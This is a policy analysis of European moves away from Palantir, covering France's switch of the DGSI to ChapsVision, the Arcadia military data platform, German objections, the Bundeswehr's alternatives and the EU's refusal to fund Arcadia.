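In an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the left-wing LFI group named two French dependencies on Palantir: Maven, through NATO, and Gotham, at the DGSI, the domestic intelligence service. The DGSI had used Palantir since 2016. In December 2025 Palantir announced that the service had renewed its contract for another three years, according to The Next Web's *France's intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival* (2026).

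On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that ChapsVision would replace Palantir at the DGSI. Citing the Anthropic order as an example, he said that France could not depend on "the goodwill of some partners" (SOFX, *France cuts DGSI's Palantir contract six months after renewal, selects ChapsVision*). Palantir replied that its contract remained fully in force. Lecornu's office then said that the DGSI would keep using Palantir's tools until it had integrated ChapsVision's, "to avoid a capability gap". *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says* (Landauro, 2026) reported that this would probably take several years.

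The Anthropic order gave Lecornu a timely argument, but it is unlikely to have caused the decision. Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France's ChapsVision* (2026), from a little-known outlet, reports that ChapsVision won one part of the DGSI's project in 2024 and the second in June 2026. It also reports that the government says the procurement was already under way when the service renewed its Palantir contract. That would make the renewal less contradictory than it looks, because the service needed software to use until the French product was ready.

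If the renewed contract runs its full term, Palantir will have supplied the DGSI for about 12 years. The agency's experience shows that a state can leave Palantir, but only slowly, even when the government is determined to leave and a French alternative exists. An army that adopted Maven today should expect a similarly slow exit.

German media reported in May 2026 that Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, had also chosen ChapsVision's ArgonOS software. TechCentral.ie's *German intelligence service opts for French Palantir alternative* (2026) reports that the BfV's president, Sinan Selen, had said earlier that he wanted to depend less on American technology. DW found no official confirmation of the purchase from ChapsVision or the BfV.

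Members of the German parliament then asked some of the right questions: who would maintain and update ArgonOS and from where, whether the data would stay on the BfV's own servers, and whether users could retrace how the software reached a result. The government refused to answer, even in classified form, saying in the Bundestag's *Softwareankauf durch das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2026) that details would expose the service's capabilities. It also declined to rule out Palantir in future and promised to decide case by case, with control of data and transparency among its criteria.

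The secrecy is understandable, but outsiders know the nationality of the reported supplier and almost nothing else about how sovereign the system is. For Germany, ChapsVision is a foreign company too. Neither government has published a comparison of ArgonOS with Palantir's software, so the two choices are evidence of political preference but little evidence of quality.

### Arcadia against the five tests

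| Test | What is known about Arcadia | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | Servers at French command posts; no company is to own the data exclusively | Rules for suppliers' maintenance staff |
| Law | The named partners are French or European | A list of subcontractors and their owners |
| Switching off | Local hubs are meant to work without a distant centre | A long trial without any supplier's help |
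| Code | Unknown | A contract that gives the ministry the source code |
| Chips and models | Chips probably American; Mistral is a partner | A parts list, and copies of the models in the ministry's hands |

Arcadia should do well on reading and switching off, if the Army builds it as General Justel described it. The source code is a bigger gap than it may seem. In Chatelain's data on 417 specialised applications elsewhere in the French state, the public bodies using them owned the code of 286, so it would be quite ordinary for the armed forces ministry to ask to own Arcadia's. It would also need people who could read the code. AMIAD, which planned to employ 300 people by 2026, could supply some of them, but it has many other projects.

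Arcadia will probably depend on foreign companies most heavily for its hardware. According to Theatrum Belli, the French forces' AI programmes run on graphics processors from Nvidia, an American company with a near-monopoly. Nvidia designs the chips, and manufacturers in Asia, chiefly Taiwan's TSMC, produce them. No European company offers an equivalent that the Army could order instead. French officers have not said which chips the data hubs contain, but they are probably Nvidia's.

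The software an application runs on may be foreign too. The ministry told Chatelain's inquiry that it uses software from Microsoft and Red Hat, both American companies. Theatrum Belli reports that the forces have run on Microsoft software since 2008 and that 85% of their IT purchases go to ten suppliers, all foreign. If the computers in an Arcadia command post run Windows, the French application will rely on an American company for the operating system's security updates.

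Some of these dependencies could cause harm sooner than others. A chip already in a hub keeps working after an embargo, whereas a model on somebody else's server stops at once. The Army can therefore deal with part of the chip problem by buying spares. If 500 hubs each held two processors and 5% of them failed every year, the Army would need 50 replacements a year, or 250 over five years. At €10,000 each, those would cost €2.5 million, which is very little for a programme of this kind. The forces already do something similar for the American catapults on their aircraft carrier, which Cormier-Bouligeon said they could maintain for several months without outside help. Spares would keep the existing hubs running but would not let the Army expand the network or train much larger models.

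For AI models, having a copy may matter more than the developer's nationality. If the ministry stores a complete copy of a Mistral model on its own disks, Mistral cannot withdraw it. The same is true of an American or Chinese model that its developer has released for anyone to download, although the Army would have to worry about what the developer had trained into it. A French model that ran only on Mistral's servers would be less dependable than either, especially for a command post that could not reach those servers because its radios were jammed.

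American components could also complicate exports. Under US arms-export rules (ITAR), a single controlled part can give the US government a say over who may buy the whole product. The deputy Édouard Bénard reminded the Assemblée nationale committee that the United States had held up a sale of 30 Rafale fighters to Egypt in 2018 over American parts in a missile. Saintoul thought these rules affected France's sales more than its own use of its weapons. Ordinary commercial chips usually fall under separate, looser American controls, so the risk to Arcadia is probably smaller than for a missile. But France plans to offer the system to its European partners, and they may ask about its American components.

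### What the June designation changes

Vautrin, the armed forces minister, designated defence AI an "essential security interest" on 19 June 2026, three days after Lecornu's announcement about the DGSI. The Ministère des Armées wanted exceptional purchasing procedures because, it said, ordinary ones often cannot provide speed, the latest technology and trusted suppliers all at once.

EU law normally requires member states to open large contracts to competition and treat bidders from other member states equally. The ministry did not name the exception it meant to use, but it is almost certainly Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state take measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with producing or trading arms. Under it, the ministry could approach one trusted company without advertising the contract across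 Europe, which would account for the time Vautrin hopes to save.

Even with the designation, the ministry's lawyers would have to defend each purchase. The EU's Court of Justice reads the exception narrowly and expects a government to show why, in the particular case, the normal rules would not have protected the interest at stake. By declaring that interest in advance, Vautrin gave the lawyers a better starting point.

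Vautrin said the decision put AI on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. Intelligence is an awkward example, because its status did not stop the DGSI from using an American supplier, Palantir, for ten years when it had no French product it considered good enough. The AI designation does not ban foreign suppliers either, so the ministry can still buy American chips.

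For Arcadia, the decision could make it easier to choose French or other trusted suppliers and to insist on access to their code. It could also bring back the lock-in that Justel wants to avoid, if a ministry in a hurry gave one company the central software without competition. Companies were still competing for Arcadia contracts in October, so the ministry had apparently not done this. If it does, German bidders could be among those excluded, which would do little to ease Berlin's fear of replacing dependence on the United States with dependence on France.

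## Germany's objections, its own platform and the EU funding refusal

On 3 September 2026, Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali of Politico described internal German government notes about Arcadia that expressed this fear. The German defence ministry declined to comment to Politico. TNW summarised the article but had not seen the notes.

### What the officials wrote

The officials objected mainly that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defence companies, and they named the same four as General Justel. They wrote that work with Arcadia "must not undermine national efforts to build a sovereign data-integration platform". They also accepted that Germany would have to exchange information with the French system so that any German system built later could work alongside it.

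"Exclusively French" does not accurately describe Airbus. The German and French states each own about a tenth of the company, and its defence division is based near Munich. But Airbus may have only a small part in Arcadia, and the other three companies fit the description.

European countries sometimes use their partners' dependence on them as leverage. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which held up British and French weapons containing German parts. French officials complained at the time, so they can't easily dismiss Germany's worry about depending on a partner.

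The more ordinary risk for Germany is delay, since a French government is unlikely to cut off German troops in the middle of a war the two countries are fighting together. Suppose a German division gets a new drone and needs Arcadia to read its data within six weeks. If the French ministry controls the interfaces and has 40 requests of its own, the German request may wait a year, even without any ill will.

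Berlin is open to buying French software. Germany's domestic intelligence service has reportedly chosen the French company ChapsVision, and the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have also considered it. But buying one French product for an agency is a smaller commitment than building an army's command system on a design that another government controls.

The French armed forces ministry did not respond to Politico, but Vautrin had told the Senate in June that her ministry fully backed Arcadia as a sovereign alternative to Maven that would meet NATO standards. Meeting those standards would address doubts about compatibility but not Germany's concern about control.

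Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the DGA, came closer to a reply in November. He told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post (*European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*), that Arcadia would include multiple suppliers, but he did not say that any would be German. The DGA plans to award at least some contracts by the end of the year and to have a version ready for field use by mid-2027.

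### Why the Bundeswehr left Palantir out

Berlin had already turned away from Palantir for its armed forces. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the Bundeswehr's cyber command, told the newspaper Handelsblatt in April that he did not see a contract for the company "happening at all at the moment". He said the Bundeswehr was interested in what the software could do, but that giving industry staff access to the national database was "simply inconceivable at the moment" (Burger, 2026, *Germany’s military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*).

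Burger's report for Reuters mentions only Palantir, and only "for now", but some accounts suggested a ban on American suppliers. In June Rommen wrote in *NATO drills*, citing Reuters, that Germany would not contract any US companies, although the article contains the same quotation from Daum as Burger's report. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project* (2026) limits the exclusion to the planned cloud and AI project and considers narrower uses still possible. That reading fits Daum's words, although Großwald is not a careful source on suppliers and wrongly attributes Thales's S3NS cloud to the German company SAP.

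In a statement quoted in *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026), Palantir denied that anyone, including the company itself, could access a customer's data without the customer's instructions, or lock the customer out of software running on local servers. It also warned that Europe could be unprepared for current threats if debates about sovereignty delayed proven tools.

Both sides may be right, because a company's engineers may have to set up its software even if the company has no access once it is running. Mapping an army's records is hard without seeing them, so Palantir's staff could do it only if the Bundeswehr gave them access.

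Taken literally, Daum's rule would cause the same problem for engineers from Thales or a German company. The Bundeswehr would have to train its own people to connect the data or make exceptions for companies it trusts. If it made exceptions only for German companies, the rule would in practice depend on nationality.

### What is known of the German platform

The Bundeswehr calls its project a data-integration platform and has published little about the design. Siebold reported on 10 September that the armed forces were evaluating 30 AI tools, most of them from German companies. Daum expected a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028. The Jerusalem Post reported that by mid-November the Bundeswehr had cut the list to a handful of tools, none of them Palantir's.

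An anonymous source told Reuters that none of the remaining products matched Palantir's, but that they would be good enough, keep national data under German control and provide about 80% of what the forces needed within a year. How much the missing 20% matters depends on what it is. A staff can manage with a clumsy planning tool, but without a connection to allied systems, a German division defending a river beside a French one would not see the enemy column the French division is tracking.

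The shortlist itself is not public, but several companies have come up in connection with the project or sell something similar.

| Company | Product or role | Known link to the Bundeswehr |
|---|---|---|
| Helsing, Munich | Clarity, an AI platform for military intelligence | Offered an early version to the German brigade in Lithuania |
| Rheinmetall, Düsseldorf | Situation-picture platform, developed with Deutsche Telekom | Says it already runs a precursor for the forces |
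| Almato, Stuttgart | Reported as an alternative to Palantir | Under examination in April |
| Orcrist, Berlin | Reported as an alternative to Palantir | Under examination in April |
| ChapsVision, Paris | Data analysis | Under examination in April and September |
| Systematic, Denmark | SitaWare, a command system | The forces already use SitaWare |

Clarity looks most like the "comparable German solutions" in the July declaration, although Helsing presented it only in November. The company told the news agency dpa-AFX that the system finds military forces and positions in large amounts of data and prepares the information for attacks with a suitable weapon. Helsing's technology chief, Robert Fink, helped build Palantir. Gundbert Scherf, one of Helsing's two chief executives, promised software that runs on an army's own infrastructure and stays under its control, which is close to what Daum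 asked for. InternetUA reports that Helsing said it could deliver the first version to the Lithuania brigade within months, but so far the only evidence is the product launch and this offer.

Rheinmetall's project is even harder to judge. *Ein Palantir mit deutscher Adresse* (2026), a blog post about a report in the business magazine WirtschaftsWoche, describes a platform that would combine satellite, drone, radar, camera and mobile-phone data in German data centres. Rheinmetall would handle military customers, while Telekom would sell the platform to power companies, airports and ports from the end of March 2027. According to the post, nobody has seen the product yet, and Telekom confirmed only that the two companies work together on drone defence.

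*The German Armed Forces are foregoing Palantir and are examining alternatives* (Wolfenstein, 2026) named Almato, Orcrist and ChapsVision among the alternatives in April. Being on that early list may not mean much, since 30 tools were under review by September.

Two of the foreign companies, ChapsVision and Systematic, are also competing for Arcadia contracts. If either won contracts in both countries, French and German staffs might end up using the same underlying software without their governments agreeing on a common system. A ChapsVision executive called Germany the company's "main focus" for the immediate future, according to The Star's *Palantir faces growing continental backlash* (2026).

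The head of the German army, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, has asked how such systems will protect data, who will train the AI and whether different platforms will work together, InternetUA reports. These questions apply equally to German and French products.

### How the EU picks common projects

France also tried to make Arcadia European by seeking to have the European Commission treat it as a European Defence Project of Common Interest, an EU status for multinational projects that can lead to EU funding. The status comes from the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *EDIP Regulation* (2025), which set up a €1.5 billion programme for the defence industry.

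A project has to promote innovation and strengthen competitiveness, among other conditions, according to Štandard's *EU Commission Proposes Five Joint Defense Projects* (2026). Under Article 35 of the regulation, the money goes to a group of member states taking part in a project, so a single ministry does not qualify, even if its software is good. The aims are to combine the countries' demand, simplify supply chains and strengthen Europe's defence industry, according to a study for the European Parliament (2026). The model is an older EU scheme for civil technology, which ordinarily requires at least four member states.

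The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council implementing decision on the establishment of European projects* sets out the procedure. The Commission invited expressions of interest on 16 February 2026, and governments had submitted nine proposals by 29 May. On 3 July it proposed five projects, and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, has to adopt the list. Any grant needs a further decision, so European project status does not guarantee funding.

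The five projects cover drones and defences against them, air and missile defence, the sea and seabed, space, and the EU's eastern border. Norway, Ukraine and 26 member states support the drone project, and Norway, Ukraine and 13 member states support the border project. None of the five is mainly a command system, so Arcadia would have been an unusual choice even with more partners, although command software would be useful in most of them.

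Heuking's *EU Commission proposes first five European Defence Projects of Common Interest* (2026) puts the EU money set aside for the five projects at €325 million and their combined ambition at about €190 billion by 2036. The EU would therefore pay less than 0.2% of the total, so each project needs partner governments that will fund the rest.

### Why Arcadia lost its €3.3 million

According to the German notes, the Commission first earmarked €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia, then concluded that it did not meet the criteria. France tried to keep the money and failed. The officials added that France in particular had criticised the decision, "as expected".

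La Lettre gives the most specific reason for the refusal, that Arcadia was "for now" too Franco-French. The successful projects each brought together about ten companies from several countries. This explanation is consistent with the German notes on the result, but neither account quotes the Commission's reasoning. The project may also have been too immature, since the notes record that France can apply again once it has been developed further.

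The €3.3 million grant was small, enough to pay for 22 engineers for one year at an assumed €150,000 each, including overheads. Arcadia may cost billions and can do without that money, but the status would have helped France present it to Germany and others as a European system.

Arcadia was missing from the Commission's list on 3 July, two weeks before France and Germany named it in their declaration. If the Commission turned it down in that round, both governments probably knew when they agreed on the declaration's wording. In that case, the declaration may have been partly a consolation for France, though nobody has said so.

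To apply again, France would need other governments willing to take part and pay, substantial work for companies from those countries, and a plan that benefits industry outside France. It would also have to wait for the Commission to consider new projects. The current EU programme ends at the close of 2027, so a late application would depend on the next EU budget.

Germany would be the most valuable partner, but its officials want to keep their distance, partly because Arcadia is so French. It will remain so if Germany and others stay away. France could change this by offering foreign companies work before asking their governments to join, and the contracts due by the end of the year are the obvious chance to do so. If all of them go to French companies, perhaps with the help of the faster purchasing rules that Vautrin introduced in June, a second application will meet the same objection.

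### What happened to the fighter and the combat cloud

France and Germany recently divided a joint project, the FCAS fighter programme. Just before the July summit, fourteen French and German researchers urged both governments to save the programme's combat cloud. They argued that a shared network mattered more to future air combat than any single aircraft.

In *Combat Cloud*, Dumont (2026) thought it was already too late. Germany had presented plans for its own combat-aviation network in November 2025, months before the joint fighter failed. He reports that in July 2026 Germany opened a €580 million tender for this network to German bidders only, naming Helsing, MBDA Deutschland, Rohde & Schwarz and Hensoldt. Thales, which had held a major role in the joint version since 2019, was left out.

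Dumont's article is an opinion piece based on other people's reporting. He wrongly expected the leaders to avoid the subject at the summit, where they promised to define a common standard for fighters and drones. His account of the tender is still the best indication of what Berlin may do about Arcadia. Germany agreed to share rules with France while paying its own companies to build the network, which is much the same arrangement proposed in the notes on Arcadia.

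The fighter and cloud projects split for different reasons. A fighter needs one overall design, and neither Dassault nor Airbus would let the other lead it. Software is easier to divide because two programs can exchange data through an agreed interface. It is also cheap enough for a large country to build alone. Germany can afford a €580 million network far more easily than a new fighter, so it has less need to compromise.

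A national tender does not guarantee independence either. According to Dumont, the American company IBM was given the initial design of the German system in 2023, which could expose the system to American law. If German officials scrutinize their own platform as closely as Arcadia, they will have to ask who supplies its underlying components.

### Interest in other countries

French officers have begun presenting Arcadia to allies, but no ally appears to have ordered it. Some countries that want an alternative to Palantir are not looking for a French one.

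Denmark had signed a seven-year deal with Palantir, according to Euronews (2026). Rommen reported in June that Denmark was looking for local solutions to replace Palantir. "Local" suggests a Danish supplier, and the Danish company Systematic is an obvious candidate.

The Netherlands looks like a better prospect. Derk Boswijk, its state secretary for defence, told parliament in early June that a full alternative to Palantir had to be available within two years. That deadline falls in mid-2028, about six months after Arcadia could enter service at the earliest. But he told Reuters in November that the Dutch would probably need a combination of Dutch and other European suppliers. He said Europe had plenty of knowledge about AI and decision-making, but that it was "very fragmented".

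Britain is planning its own system and discussing how to connect it to others, General Justel said in June. It also has a three-year paid agreement with Palantir, so it can take its time. Poland also considered European rivals, according to The Star, but bought Maven in November. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, told Reuters he has not yet found anything that combines such varied data as flexibly as Maven. A government that needs a system next year may reach the same conclusion, whatever it thinks of American suppliers.

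### Three ways it could end

France and Germany could adopt one shared system, put their own components on a common data layer, or build two national systems that exchange data.

| Outcome | What the two governments must agree on | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One shared system | One product, joint control of its code and updates, and a division of the work | Both countries are already choosing suppliers separately |
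| National components on a common layer | A data model, access rules, interfaces and a body to maintain them | Nobody is in charge of the joint study |
| Two systems that exchange data | Message formats, security labels, recognition of each other's users and regular tests | Errors in translation, and less shared analysis |

A shared system would be the most convenient for a mixed corps. A French officer could move to a German headquarters and find the same screens, and the two armies would pay for each improvement only once. But Germany would want a copy of the source code, the right to change it and German engineers who understood it, so that it could maintain the system alone if the two countries fell out. France would have to accept German vetoes over a system it is developing to avoid depending on anyone else. There is also little time to arrange this, because both countries aim to have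 early versions in the field in 2027.

With a common layer, the two countries could keep different applications. Thales might supply the French planning tool and Helsing the German one, while both read the same tracks from the same kind of server. If the German tool turned out better, a French staff could try it without reconnecting every sensor. The two ministries would have to agree on what counts as a unit, a sighting or a target, stop their suppliers from adding private versions, and fund a small permanent team to approve changes. This fits the July declaration's idea of a backbone. The new armaments dialogue could set it up, but would have to do so before the German system comes into full use in 2028.

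Two national systems need the least agreement, and the German officials already accept that they will have to exchange data. But keeping the systems compatible would take work for as long as both were in use. In an invented example, each system is updated four times a year, and ten engineers spend two weeks testing each update against the other system. That is eight tests and 160 engineer-weeks a year, roughly the work of four people. If Maven joined on the same terms, each update would have to be tested against two other systems, which would take 24 tests and 480 engineer-weeks a year, the work of about 11 people. A real bill on this scale would be small compared with the cost of building a command system.

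Two national systems are therefore the most likely result unless somebody takes charge of the common layer in the next year. Precedents and the separate purchases already under way also suggest this outcome. Soldiers might hardly notice if the systems exchanged data well. If the two countries cut back on testing, a German officer beside the river could again have to type French coordinates into her software by hand.
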